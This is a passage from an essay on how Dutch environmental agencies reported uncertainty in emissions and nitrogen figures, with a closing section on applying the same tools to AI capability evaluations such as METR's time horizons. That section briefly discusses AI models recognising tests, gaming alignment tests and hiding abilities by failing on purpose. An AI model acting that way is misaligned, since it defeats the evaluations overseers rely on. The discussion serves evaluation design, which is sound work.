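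This project ran into more trouble. Its leader favoured a post-normal approach from the start, but some team members saw themselves as facilitating a discussion while others kept to the traditional job of calculating policy effects. The team found it very difficult to combine numbers with stories. It also had little contact with national policymakers, and the study was only loosely connected to the issues they were working on. The team wrote that its findings needed more work before anyone could use them for decisions. This was a serious shortcoming for an agency that exists mainly to advise the national government.

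Kunseler, who worked on the project until 2010, reprinted the team's account of it in the dissertation. Kunseler wrote in an introduction to the account that it had hardly any analytical depth, but kept it as an example of how analysts at the agency thought about their difficulties.

Eight years after the first guidance, Petersen and colleagues concluded that the agency had become visibly more open to other ways of working, but that the introduction of post-normal science was still at an early stage. Their verdict is about the agency's general approach, so it is weak evidence of how many ordinary projects used the uncertainty checklist. Both projects also looked decades ahead, where analysts can hardly avoid questions of value. Analysts writing a yearly emissions report would have had fewer reasons to experiment.

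### Clients who wanted the figures

De Wit, Kunseler and colleagues (2014) studied more ordinary work in *Aspects influencing the roles of PBL researchers*, interviewing the leaders of ten projects from 2005 to 2011. The interviewers and interviewees were colleagues, which helped people speak freely. The researchers picked some projects because they were typical of the agency and others because they were interesting, so the sample was not random.

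The questions were about clients, contacts with policymakers and the reasons for success or failure, rather than about the checklist. The answers are useful all the same, because they show what analysts were up against when they tried to be open about uncertainty:

| Project | What happened |
|---|---|
| Particulate matter (2005) | Policymakers broadly accepted the report, which led to a revision of the monitoring system |
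| Monitoring spatial policy (2006) | The ministry left out many uncertain indicators and wanted to do the evaluation itself |
| Environmental Balance (2009) | Some policymakers took the coloured ratings as a sign of pessimism |
| Nature Balance (2009) | Policymakers had mixed feelings about an evaluation that put the results in perspective |
| Making the Netherlands climate-proof (2009) | The research question kept changing |
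| Election manifestos (2010) | Some parties called the assessment too political |

The leader of the 2009 Environmental Balance thought the job included putting the results in a broader perspective. Some policymakers disagreed. De Wit and colleagues write that they "just want the figures". The colour red annoyed them most, because it meant the country would probably miss a target even if the government used every available policy instrument. Some policymakers attributed the red ratings to the analysts' pessimism.

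The agency could have tested that accusation by counting how many of the targets it rated red were later met. On the scale it introduced in 2005, red meant that a target had less than a one-in-three chance of being met. If the agency had rated 30 targets red, the country should have met fewer than ten of them, and meeting 20 would have supported the critics. De Wit and colleagues mention no such count. Without one, analysts had little to say to a client who disliked the colour, especially as the ratings rested partly on expert judgement.

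The work on particulate matter is the clearest success. Policymakers called the subject "a nightmare dossier", and the debate was deadlocked. The analysts set out the uncertainties in the measurements and assessments, described how the responsible authorities were dealing with them, and stressed that policymakers had to decide what to do about them. The agency wrote the report on its own initiative, so no client could ask for just the figures. The deadlock probably helped too, because people who cannot agree on the facts may welcome a neutral account of why they disagree.

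In the project on spatial policy, the ministry dealt with uncertainty by narrowing the subject. If a client removes the indicators that are hard to measure, the analysts can report small margins of uncertainty for the rest, and the study looks more reliable than one that kept them all. The checklist's questions about problem framing and indicators are meant to expose such choices, but an analyst who notices one still has to persuade the client to put the indicators back.

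De Wit and colleagues cite research on German government institutes by Kropp and Wagner, who found that officials welcomed help in defining a problem while they were formulating a policy, but wanted hard facts once they had to get it adopted. An analyst should therefore discuss framing and uncertainty with a client as early as possible. Early discussion is not always enough, however. The climate project's client first wanted broad strategic advice and later an evaluation of infrastructure plans, so the team had to reconsider its role partway through.

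Analysts and clients sometimes negotiate how to deal with uncertainty. Willem Halffman, then at the University of Twente, found that the CPB's economists and the finance ministry had agreed to use two scenarios in the CPB's outlooks. This avoids arguments after publication, but it also gives the ministry a say in how much uncertainty the public sees.

### The accountants of the cabinet

In Dutch politics, people call the planning bureaus the "Accountants of the Cabinet". De Wit and colleagues found that analysts at the agency usually worked in this spirit, answering policymakers' questions with the best available knowledge and sometimes also setting out the policy options.

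Reporting a margin of error fits the role of an accountant. It is harder for an accountant to ask about the first three topics on the checklist, which are whether the ministry has defined the problem properly, who else should have a say, and whose values determined the choice of indicators. According to de Wit and colleagues, the post-normal approach did not go beyond managing uncertainty in most of the agency's projects. Analysts seem to have adopted the part of the approach that fitted their existing job.

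At an internal seminar in 2011, some participants worried that outsiders would stop trusting the agency if it evaluated policies it had helped to design. Others thought the agency could avoid this problem by giving design and evaluation to different people and keeping its advice clearly separate from the political decision. De Wit and colleagues warned that even these measures would not guarantee the agency's credibility.

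Turnhout and Leroy had taken a more radical position in 2004. They argued that the evidence can always be interpreted in other ways, so a planning bureau can be a useful extra source of knowledge and a party to the debate, but cannot act as a referee who announces what science has established. This may be sound philosophically, but it is awkward for an agency whose influence depends on its reputation as a referee. If a minister can dismiss the agency's figures as one party's opinion, being open about uncertainty will have weakened that influence considerably.

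Kunseler sorts the practical concerns of the agency's staff into two groups, the quality of the knowledge they produce and the legitimacy of their own role. Maarten Hajer, then the agency's director, wrote in a November 2011 blog post, which Kunseler reprints, that the agency had twice needed a crisis before it changed. The de Kwaadsteniet affair had led to a new approach to uncertainty, and a crisis over the work of the IPCC had led to a more open way of making assessments. He thought the agency's knowledge of methods was up to date. His own concern was that using the new approach got less attention than it deserved.

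The participation guidance did not settle the matter either. In 2014, when the guidance was seven years old, the agency began a large evaluation of the Natuurpact, a nature policy programme, in which researchers were to learn together with the people who carried out the policy. Verwoerd (2022), in *Towards a practice of reflexivity*, a dissertation that Kunseler co-supervised, recalls that this was "like rowing upstream", because the agency's standards of independence and objectivity worked to keep science and policy strictly apart.

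### What the auditors heard

In 2012 the agency's advisory board asked eight international experts to judge the quality of its work. The committee, led by Lea Kauppi of the Finnish Environment Institute, visited the agency for a week in November and interviewed managers, researchers, and people from ministries and partner institutes.

*International Scientific Evaluation of PBL 2008-2012* (2013), the report of the International PBL Audit Committee, was very positive overall and called the agency's guidance on uncertainty and on participation state of the art. But the committee had heard repeatedly that working-level staff did not know, recognise or use either of them. It examined eight projects and found little or no reference to uncertainty in three.

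The committee chose these eight projects from a list of 15 that the agency supplied. The agency described the list as representative, but the committee noted that it could not check this. The agency had little reason to include its weakest work, so the share of reports that neglected uncertainty may have been higher than three in eight. Authors can fill in the checklist and still neglect uncertainty in their report, or treat it well without the checklist, so the interviews are better evidence about the guidance than the projects are.

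If working staff did not know the guidance in 2012, either the agency's rule making it compulsory had lapsed or nobody was enforcing it. The 2008 merger may partly explain this, since it brought in researchers from the spatial institute who had not been through the training of 2003 to 2005.

The committee also found general weaknesses in quality control, which could easily have let a team skip the uncertainty checklist without anyone noticing. The agency required seminars at the start, middle and end of a project for only about twenty prominent publications. Project leaders chose their own reviewers, and some researchers counted comments from policymakers as scientific review. The agency had admitted in a self-evaluation that researchers were often too busy with their own projects to review their colleagues' work.

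Analysts were going to have even less time, because budget cuts required the agency to shrink to 165 full-time posts by 2015. None of this shows that analysts found the checklist too long, but people who have no time to read a colleague's draft are unlikely to choose to fill in an extra form.

Analysts did value help from people. From 2011 the agency had a chief scientist, who spent two days a week on quality control and led its internal academy. Some researchers told the committee that they could trust the chief scientist with questions about methods, but many others did not know what the chief scientist was for. The agency also had a department that could check a report's statistics on request.

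The committee recommended more training in the guidance and more use of it. Training would help staff who had never heard of the guidance, but would do less for those who knew it but were too busy to use it, or whose clients did not want to hear about uncertainty. When PBL (2013) announced the audit's results, it said it would, among other things, apply its guidance documents better, but did not say how.

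### A shorter checklist

In December 2013 the agency published a second edition of the guidance, by Petersen and colleagues. Its 34 pages replaced the mini-checklist, the quickscan questionnaire and the separate list of hints, which together ran to about 95 pages. The hints now appear directly under the relevant questions, so analysts no longer have to look them up in another document.

| Part of the 2003 set | What happened to it by 2013 |
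|---|---|
| Mini-checklist and quickscan questionnaire | Revised, with the same six topics |
| Hints and actions list | Condensed and merged into the questionnaire |
| Detailed Guidance | Kept in the 2003 version |
| Tool catalogue | Kept in the 2004 version |
| Advice on stakeholders | Kept in brief, with a reference to the participation guidance |
| Advice on communication | Kept in brief, with a separate guide and a background report |

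The set had also gained a 2006 checklist for uncertainty in maps. The full set still ran to close to 200 pages, not counting the maps checklist and the background report on communication. Only the part that most analysts would see first had become shorter, but cuts were most likely to make a difference there.

The third topic on the checklist, which in 2003 was the choice of indicators, now covers "indicators/visualisations". Petersen and colleagues explain that some studies explore a problem through designs rather than data or models. They were probably thinking of the agency's spatial researchers, who had joined in 2008 and to whom questions about indicators would have made little sense.

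A team now fills in a table of up to a dozen kinds of stakeholders, from international institutions to unorganised citizens. For each kind, the team notes its view of the problem and whether involving it would add knowledge to the study, build support for the study, or inform the stakeholders themselves. According to the accompanying hint, analysts may feel tempted to present their results as more certain than they are if stakeholders don't consider the problem important, and this could backfire.

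Another hint is to be prepared for people who may go to the media to "play up some uncertain issues". Anyone who remembered 1999 would have thought of de Kwaadsteniet. The advice is sensible, but it is worded as if such people were only a nuisance, and de Kwaadsteniet had a point about the margins.

The agency published its 26-page *Guide for Uncertainty Communication* separately in 2013. In the Dutch version, *Gids voor Onzekerheidscommunicatie*, the agency explains that the guide is not a protocol, because every situation calls for its own approach. Like the practical guide announced in 2008, it tells writers to start from their readers and what matters to them.

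The second edition lists the volumes it replaces in its opening pages but does not explain why they were shortened. In its announcement, the agency referred only to further methodological development and "a decade of fruitful use". Ten months earlier, the audit committee had reported that working staff did not know the guidance. Both accounts could be true if a small group used the guidance well and most of their colleagues did not use it. The shorter edition was probably not a response to the audit, since the authors' own list of volumes gives its date as 2012.

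### Who was asking

Petersen helped direct the work on the guidance. He also co-wrote the 2011 evaluation and the working paper on the ten projects, and supervised Kunseler's dissertation. The audit committee thanked him, among other staff, for their assistance. Leroy, who had co-written the participation guidance, and Hajer, the former director, sat on the committee that examined the dissertation. This overlap is not improper, since few people study uncertainty in environmental advice, and those who care enough to evaluate a guidance often helped write it.

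Being insiders also helped the researchers. Project leaders told de Wit and colleagues about quarrels with clients that they might have kept from an outsider, and Kunseler had attended the meetings of The Sustainable City. These researchers were also open about bad news. The 2011 evaluation described an early stage, and the working paper stated that ten projects were too few to generalise from.

The researchers' shared assumptions are a bigger problem than any wish to flatter the agency. Petersen and colleagues asked how far the agency had moved towards post-normal science, and took for granted that this was the right direction. A policymaker who only wanted the figures would have asked whether they had improved, and an analyst with a deadline might have asked whether the checklist had ever caught a mistake. Researchers who see the old style as technocratic are less likely to ask what was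 good about it.

The audit is the most independent of these sources. The committee's eight members came from outside the agency, and several had no obvious reason to care whether the guidance succeeded. But the committee had a week for the visit and many other subjects to cover. It did not report how many people said they did not use the guidance, which departments they worked in, or what their reasons were.

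The agency could easily have filled this gap with an anonymous questionnaire. It had fewer than 250 staff, so it could have asked everyone whether they knew the guidance, whether their last project had used it, and what they had changed in the report as a result. The last answer would have been the most valuable, because anyone could have checked it against the draft.

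## Uncertainty in Dutch environmental reports since 2018

The web version of the uncertainty guidance was still online in July 2026. Its acknowledgements page, PBL's *Gedetailleerde leidraad*, uses the agency's present name but describes it as part of RIVM, which the agency left in 2006. Someone evidently replaced the acronym without updating the rest of the sentence.

A page can stay online for years without anyone using it, so references to the guidance in the agency's recent work would be better evidence that it is still in use. The obvious place to look is the Climate and Energy Outlook (Klimaat- en Energieverkenning), which the Climate Act requires PBL to publish every year and which gives a range for most of its forecasts.

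There is little evidence that Dutch environmental reports since 2018 have drawn on the uncertainty guidance RIVM issued in 2003. The section on uncertainty in PBL's *Klimaat- en Energieverkenning 2024* (2024) refers readers to a 2017 publication by Adriaan van der Welle and others for the method. Van der Welle's *Beschrijving KEV-onzekerheidsmodel* (2021) lists the most important literature behind the calculation. The list omits the guidance, though it includes RIVM's 1990 inventory of methods and a 2003 report from ECN, the energy research centre that later became part of the research organisation TNO.

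Teams at PBL may still fill in the checklist without citing it. But the 2005 Environmental Balance cited the guidance, whereas the Outlook uses a method from the energy modellers' own tradition.

### How PBL builds the range

The Outlook is mainly used to check progress towards the legal climate target of cutting emissions in 2030 to 55% below their 1990 level. PBL and its partners, including TNO, Statistics Netherlands and RIVM, start with a central projection. In the 2025 edition, *Klimaat- en Energieverkenning 2025* (van Sebille, Abels-van Overveld et al., 2025), this was 114 megatonnes of greenhouse gases in 2030, half the 228 megatonnes emitted in 1990.

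Experts on each sector list what could make the projection wrong. For each item they estimate a low and a high value for its effect on emissions, using model runs where possible and their own judgement otherwise. The uncertainty model normally turns these two values into a triangular probability distribution, in which small deviations are more likely than large ones and one draw in ten falls outside the experts' values. It then draws a deviation for every uncertainty, adds them up and repeats this 100,000 times. PBL reports the middle 90% of the results as the range. The uncertainty model does not rerun the underlying energy models for each draw, so the range depends heavily on the experts' estimates of the separate effects.

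The sectors' deviations from the central projection partly cancel out. In the 2019 edition, the ranges for the five sectors add up to 15 megatonnes below the central projection and 21 above it, but the national range was 9 below to 14 above. The deviations cancel less when they tend to occur together. Suppose economic growth could shift emissions by 4 megatonnes either way in industry and by another 4 in transport. If the shifts were independent, the combined range would be a little under 6 megatonnes either way. With a correlation of 0.8, which van der Welle often assumes when one uncertainty affects several sectors, it would be about 7.5. Van der Welle acknowledges that these correlations are fairly rough estimates without empirical support, and that they have an important effect on the result.

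The 2025 edition projected 2030 emissions of 107 to 125 megatonnes, a cut of 45–53%. The target allows 102. The country would have to cut a further 13 megatonnes to have an even chance of meeting the target, or 22 to have a 95% chance. The second figure is roughly the gap between the top of the range and the target. These two figures are probably more useful to ministers than the range, because they show how much more the country would have to cut to be more certain of success.

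### What the range leaves out

Van Sebille and colleagues name the main uncertainties in the range, and PBL's 2024 edition and van der Welle explain what is missing:

| Uncertainty | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Supply and demand for electricity in other countries | Inside, through several scenarios |
| Energy prices, economic growth and the weather | Inside |
| Timing of large projects, such as the Aramis scheme for storing carbon dioxide | Inside |
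| How people and companies respond to policy | Inside |
| Errors in the emission statistics | Outside as a rule |
| Policy announced after the cut-off date | Outside, with rare exceptions |
| Wars, major disasters and pandemics | Outside |
| Sudden technological breakthroughs | Outside |
| The structure of the models | Mostly outside |

PBL leaves out errors in the statistics on the grounds, given in the 2005 Balance, that they largely cancel out when the target is a percentage. This argument still has the weakness that a change in method can shift the figures. New methods for estimating emissions from land use lowered the 2025 edition's figure for 2030 by about 1 megatonne, without any change on the land itself.

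Shocks such as pandemics, which the uncertainty model ignores, can matter much more. The Netherlands also has a European emissions budget of 829 megatonnes for 2021–2030, which covers sectors such as transport, buildings and farming. PBL expects the country to stay well within it, at 781 to 816 megatonnes. According to PBL's *Reaching the 2030 climate goal is extremely unlikely*, high gas prices and measures against COVID-19 played a significant role in this.

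Policy also keeps changing after the cut-off date. For the 2025 edition, this was 1 January for the main projection and 1 May for additional plans. In July the government suspended a carbon levy on industry. PBL expected that abolishing the levy would raise 2030 emissions by up to 2 megatonnes. In August the government postponed half of a large offshore wind farm until 2032. The range doesn't account for either decision, and both make the target harder to reach.

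In 2021 van der Welle called the range for 2030 merely indicative. Behaviour, geopolitics and the structure of the economy could all change over nine years, which made it much harder to interpret the range as a probability. In 2024 PBL began to publish the chance of meeting the 2030 targets. The shorter horizon partly justifies this, since 2030 was by then six years away instead of nine.

But the electricity sector remains a problem. PBL wrote in 2024 that it could not identify a most plausible path for Dutch electricity production because so much depended on prices, weather and power plants abroad. In the uncertainty matrix, this would be scenario uncertainty, which is described without probabilities, but PBL has to assign probabilities to calculate the chance of meeting a target.

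This hardly affects the main conclusion. In the 2025 edition, the bottom of the range was 7 megatonnes below the central projection and the target was 12 below it, so the lower half of the range would have to be about 70% wider to reach the target. The result is closer with the additional plans included, because the range then starts at 103 megatonnes. PBL put the chance of meeting the target at less than 5% in this case too. Slightly different assumptions might have raised it to 5% or 10%, but meeting the target would still be unlikely.

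### From "within the range" to "less than 5%"

Until 2023, PBL reported only whether a target was inside or outside the range. In the 2023 edition, PBL announced that the 55% target was within reach for the first time, provided everything turned out favourably. A written question in the Tweede Kamer (2024) quotes that edition's range as about 46–57%, so the target was inside the range but near its upper end.

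PBL later admitted that not everyone had understood how small the chance of meeting the target was. When it calculated the chance afterwards, it got about 15%. Readers could learn little from the phrase "within the range", because it would also have applied to a target with an 85% chance of being met.

Since 2024, PBL has printed the chance itself, rounded to the nearest 5%, and has added a fixed term where that helps:

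| Chance of meeting the target | Dutch term | English equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Heel erg onwaarschijnlijk | Extremely unlikely |
| About 5–15% | Erg onwaarschijnlijk | Very unlikely |
| About 20–35% | Onwaarschijnlijk | Unlikely |
| About 40–60% | Even waarschijnlijk als onwaarschijnlijk | As likely as not |
| About 65–80% | Waarschijnlijk | Likely |
| About 85–95% | Erg waarschijnlijk | Very likely |
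| Over 95% | Heel erg waarschijnlijk | Extremely likely |

The new scale is better than the 2005 scale, whose middle term, "fifty-fifty", covered anything from 33% to 66%. The new middle band of 40–60% matches what readers of the 2005 Balance understood by "about as likely as not". PBL does not explain where it got the new scale, so the match may be a coincidence.

Placement is also better in the 2025 edition. The first sentence of the summary gives both the percentage and the term, so readers no longer need an appendix.

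### What readers did with the chance

Ministers have not disputed the figures. In October 2024, before the Outlook came out, the climate minister asked PBL to discuss the provisional results. The slides for these talks, PBL's *Aandachtspunten voor klimaatbeleid 2030 n.a.v. de KEV 2024* (2024), give a range for the electricity sector, from beating its target by 2.8 megatonnes to missing it by 7.4, and attribute much of that range to developments abroad. When the cabinet sent the Outlook to parliament, it repeated PBL's term "extremely unlikely" and concluded that alternative measures were necessary.

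According to a study on Greenpeace's website (2025), the package of measures that the climate ministry presented in spring 2025 was supposed to save 10 to 12 megatonnes and so bring the target back "within the range", at 50–57%. PBL had earlier dropped that phrase as unclear. According to the same study, PBL had calculated that an even chance of meeting the target required 16 megatonnes, so the package would have fallen short even if it had worked as planned. That September, van Sebille and colleagues could attribute only about 4 megatonnes to all the additional policy concrete enough to calculate.

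The newest edition, PBL's *Grote kloof tussen ambitie en beleid richting 2040; emissiereductie 2030 stagneert* (September 2026), projects a cut of 46–53%, or 47–54% with additional policy, and again puts the chance of meeting the 2030 target below 5%. The projection for 2030 had hardly changed in three years, which PBL blames on political deadlock. The government understood the warning and repeated it in a letter to parliament, but it did not adopt enough policy to improve the odds.

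Other readers handled the range with varying care. Dagblad010's newspaper report *PBL ziet verduurzaming stagneren, doel 2050 wordt enorme opgave* (2026) gave both the 47–54% range and PBL's description of the chance as very small.

NVDE's *Halvering uitstoot is prestatie van formaat* (2026), a statement from the Dutch sustainable energy association, wrongly announced that the new Outlook confirmed that emissions would be halved by 2030. A year earlier, when the ranges were nearly identical, PBL had put the chance of a 49% cut at about 50% in the main projection and about 75% with additional policy. The chance of a 50% cut must have been slightly lower in both cases.

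A second study on the campaigners' website, Greenpeace's *Effectinschatting klimaatmaatregelen coalitieakkoord* (2026), was more careful. It used the 2025 edition to give an expected shortfall of about 5 percentage points, with a range of 0.5 to 10. But that range combines two projections, one with additional policy (roughly 0.5 to 8 points) and one without it (roughly 2 to 10 points).

### The Outlook and the six questions

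The Outlook does best on communication, one of the six topics on the checklist that Petersen and colleagues revised in 2013. It gives readers a range, a probability, a term with a fixed meaning and the extra cuts needed to raise that probability.

It also covers the uncertainties fairly well, though readers need the 2021 description of the model to find most of what the range omits. The summary of the 2025 edition gives the chance as below 5% but leaves out that this assumes a world without wars or pandemics.

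The report tells readers much less about its knowledge base than the checklist was meant to. The 2025 edition lists the future of the Tata Steel works, the area of greenhouses and the way households heat their homes as large uncertainties, but does not rate how well founded each estimate is. Some of the experts' low and high values may come from years of data and others from a guess, and nobody can tell which are which after 100,000 draws. A pedigree score for the ten or so largest uncertainties would fill this gap with modest extra work, since the experts already have to explain large changes in their estimates from one year to the next.

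The law sets a national target as a percentage of emissions in 1990, which settles much of the framing and the choice of indicators. The advisory group for the 2025 edition had members from five ministries, the Council of State and the institutes that contribute to the Outlook, but none from industry, farming or environmental groups. Leaving these groups out may be reasonable for a yearly calculation, but using the checklist would have prompted the team to justify it.

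### Nitrogen and the single permit

RIVM's figures for nitrogen deposition have drawn much more criticism. Nitrogen compounds from farms, traffic and industry settle on heaths, bogs and dunes and damage them. Under the European Habitats Directive, authorities may permit a project only if they are certain it will not harm a protected site. Many Dutch sites already receive more nitrogen than they can tolerate, so even a tiny addition can block a permit.

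Nobody can measure the nitrogen from a barn before it is built, and afterwards no instrument can separate it from nitrogen from other sources. The authorities therefore need a model, and they have to use RIVM's AERIUS Calculator, which relies on the same dispersion model as the national deposition maps. The Calculator estimates how much nitrogen a project adds to each hectare of protected nature and treats anything below 0.005 moles (0.07 grams) per hectare per year as zero. The land may already receive well over a thousand moles per hectare per year.

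For years, RIVM had published an uncertainty margin of roughly 30% for average deposition in the country and roughly 70% for deposition at a single place. These margins apply to total deposition, and a model can be wrong about the total but right about how much one barn contributes. Still, a reader who knew the margins would have hesitated to refuse a permit over a hundredth of a mole. Officials could not take the uncertainty into account, because the permit rules required them to enter one number and compare it with one threshold.

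In May 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, struck down the government's nitrogen programme. The programme had allowed permits in anticipation of improvements in nature that were not certain. Many building projects and farm expansions stalled, and that October angry farmers drove their tractors to RIVM's offices. The government asked an expert committee, led by Leen Hordijk, to examine how RIVM measured and calculated nitrogen.

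In its final report of June 2020, the committee judged the methods good enough for use at the national scale but found AERIUS Calculator unfit for granting permits. The rules required far more local detail than the science could support. The calculator also treated sources unequally, ignoring nitrogen from road traffic beyond five kilometres but applying no such limit to farms. The committee recommended taking more measurements, using several models side by side and adopting a coarser scale for permits.

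In 1999, RIVM was criticized for leaving out its uncertainty margins. Twenty years later it was publishing them, but this did not prevent the dispute, because the people who wrote the permit rules had not used them.

The government has since fixed the unequal treatment but not the excessive detail. After the Council of State criticised the five-kilometre limit in a motorway case in January 2021, the government introduced a 25-kilometre limit for all sources from 2022, but authorities continued to use AERIUS hectare by hectare. Later judgments were mostly about legal requirements rather than the model. The Council of State ended an exemption for construction in November 2022 and restricted the offsetting of emissions within a single site in December 2024. In January 2025 a court in The Hague ordered the state to bring half of the nitrogen-sensitive nature below the critical level by the end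 of 2030. The cabinet presented another nitrogen package on 26 June 2026, too late for PBL to include in that year's Outlook.

In 2025 the cabinet also proposed raising the permit threshold 200-fold, from 0.005 moles to 1 mole. Supporters argue that below this level nobody can reliably attribute a calculated amount to a particular project. Opponents reply that a thousand barns that each add half a mole still do damage. They also argue that the law requires certainty that a project is harmless, so the same uncertainty should count against the applicant. A higher threshold would accurately reflect what the model cannot show about one barn, but it would protect nature only if the government limited the total in some other way.

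## What an AI safety institute could expect from a similar checklist

AI evaluators already report uncertainty in their own ways, so an AI safety institute that borrowed the Dutch checklist would be building on existing practice. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, does much of what a government would want from such an institute, so its 2026 work is a good place to look for what the Dutch tools could add.

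### Intervals, graded words and redaction notices

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

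The margins can be very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of the model Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the number literally. METR had few very long tasks, and it had guessed how long a person would need for many of them.

Other people have been less careful with the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople posting screenshots of it to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers, although its tasks came from software engineering. The chart also matters to governments. According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, it is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which synthesizes the science on AI capabilities and risks. The caveats could be lost before the chart reaches governments,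 as happened to caveats when numbers passed between Dutch models.

Developers tend to express likelihood in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". In four supporting claims, the report calls it "unlikely" twice and "somewhat unlikely" twice.

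Whatever percentages these words stand for, the step from them to "very unlikely" depends on whether the four lines of evidence are independent. Suppose two checks would each miss a badly misaligned model one time in five. Both would miss it one time in 25 if they fail for unrelated reasons, but one time in five if both fail whenever the model realises it is being tested. On pages 67 and 68, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

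METR also has two habits that suit fast-moving and partly secret work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives the exact period it covers, 16 February to 16 March. It also states whether the companies removed anything that mattered to the conclusions.

Neither METR nor Anthropic appears to use NUSAP or the uncertainty matrix. In NUSAP's terms, they report the Spread fairly often but have no standard place to report the Pedigree.

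### Twenty-seven hours in NUSAP form

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time horizons on 20 November with new, harder tasks. The best public models reached 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. The NUSAP entry below is only an illustration. METR did not write it, and other people would choose different scores.

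| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 27 |
| Unit | Hours a skilled person needs for a task that the best public model completes half the time, November 2026 |
| Spread | About 12 to 62, from errors in the human times alone |
| Assessment | Possibly too low for these tasks, probably too high as a guide to everyday work |
| Pedigree (0–4) | Proxy 2, empirical basis 2, method 3, validation 1 |

The Spread comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong. ErnestScribbler points out that METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact, even when there were few attempts. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. This range is not a confidence interval, and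 it leaves out the uncertainty from having few long tasks.

METR's averages exclude people who gave up, although someone who quits after 20 hours has shown that a task is long. Counting failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which would raise a 27-hour horizon to between 35 and 40 hours.

Evidence from everyday work suggests the opposite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google had published on tasks inside the companies. Models succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks that took people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The extrapolations were 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly 6 and 9 hours. One can't divide 27 hours by these ratios, because they concern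 a different success rate and extrapolated scores. But OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones, so it is believable that benchmarks overstate how long a task models can complete in everyday work.

The Pedigree uses the four criteria from the Dutch paint study. The empirical basis gets a 2 because METR measured the models' success directly, but the human times in the new set are mostly estimates, as Faisal notes. The method gets a 3 because outsiders have reworked the calculation and found much of it sound. Validation gets a 1 because the first comparisons with real work came out badly.

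The proxy score depends on the question an official wants answered. The tasks deserve a 3 or 4 if the question is whether AI can write a program to a clear specification, but a 1 might be fairer if it is whether AI can take over AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, although the newest models were improving. An institute would therefore have to write the question next to the score.

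The trend in time horizons is better supported than their level, as was the case for Dutch emissions. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations.

METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, though ErnestScribbler could not check this. If so, the hard tasks look too short, the newest models' estimated horizons are too low, and progress is faster than the chart shows.

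Increasing a time horizon by the same multiple may also not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

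### The same figure in the matrix

These are the main uncertainties in the 27 hours, again as an illustration:

| Row | Uncertainty | Level | Due to | Knowledge base | Role of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Whether checkable tasks resemble the work that worries governments | Recognised ignorance | Lack of knowledge | Weak | Large |
| Expert judgement | Estimated human times for long tasks | Statistical and scenario | Lack of knowledge | Weak | Small |
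| Model: structure | How difficulty for AI rises with human time | Statistical | Lack of knowledge | Fair | Small |
| Model: inputs | Tools and computing time that testers allow | Scenario | Variability | Fair | Medium |
| Data | Few long tasks, and people who work at different speeds | Statistical | Both | Fair | Small |
| Outputs | How long the figure stays current | Scenario | Variability | Fair | Small |

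An error bar deals mainly with the rows for data and expert judgement. No error bar around the 27 covers the first row, which matters most to a minister.

A policy summary could safely include this statement: "In tests published in November 2026, the best public AI models completed about half of the tasks that take a skilled person around three and a half working days (possibly one and a half to eight). The tasks were checkable and mostly involved software, and nobody yet knows how well the models' results on them predict performance on work that needs judgement."

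The long sentence is better than the short versions. The headline on Faisal's article describes AI finishing a week's worth of human work, but omits that AI fails as often as it succeeds on tasks of this length. A manager who handed over a week's work because of the headline would need someone to check all of it.

### No agreed chain from test to harm

The matrix suits subjects like air pollution, where analysts can link emissions to concentrations, exposure and illness, and know roughly which links exist even if they argue about them. For AI, there is no agreed chain from a time horizon of 27 hours to a catastrophe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science on losing control of AI "nascent" and writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

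The model rows in the table above therefore describe METR's scoring method, not a model of danger. An institute could fill in the matrix conscientiously and still end up with five rows about measurement and only one cell about its biggest problem.

The Dutch trial on assumptions in the fifth Environmental Outlook is a better model. Its participants listed the assumptions behind a result and scored each one. An institute could list and score the claims in a developer's risk report in the same way. For Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, reviewers would score how directly anyone had tested it and how many informed critics would accept it. They would learn which claims are weakest, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

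Another problem is that the matrix attributes uncertainty to lack of knowledge or to variability, and neither fits very well when a model behaves differently because it is being tested. This problem does not arise when an inspector measures the solvent content of paint. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the tests of their alignment.

An institute could add a pedigree criterion for whether the model or its developer could have influenced the result. The 27-hour figure would score reasonably well. A model can hide an ability by failing on purpose, but faking a working program is harder, so deception by the model would more likely make the figure too low than too high. A test that asks a model how it would behave if nobody were watching would score badly.

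### Same verdict, different pedigree

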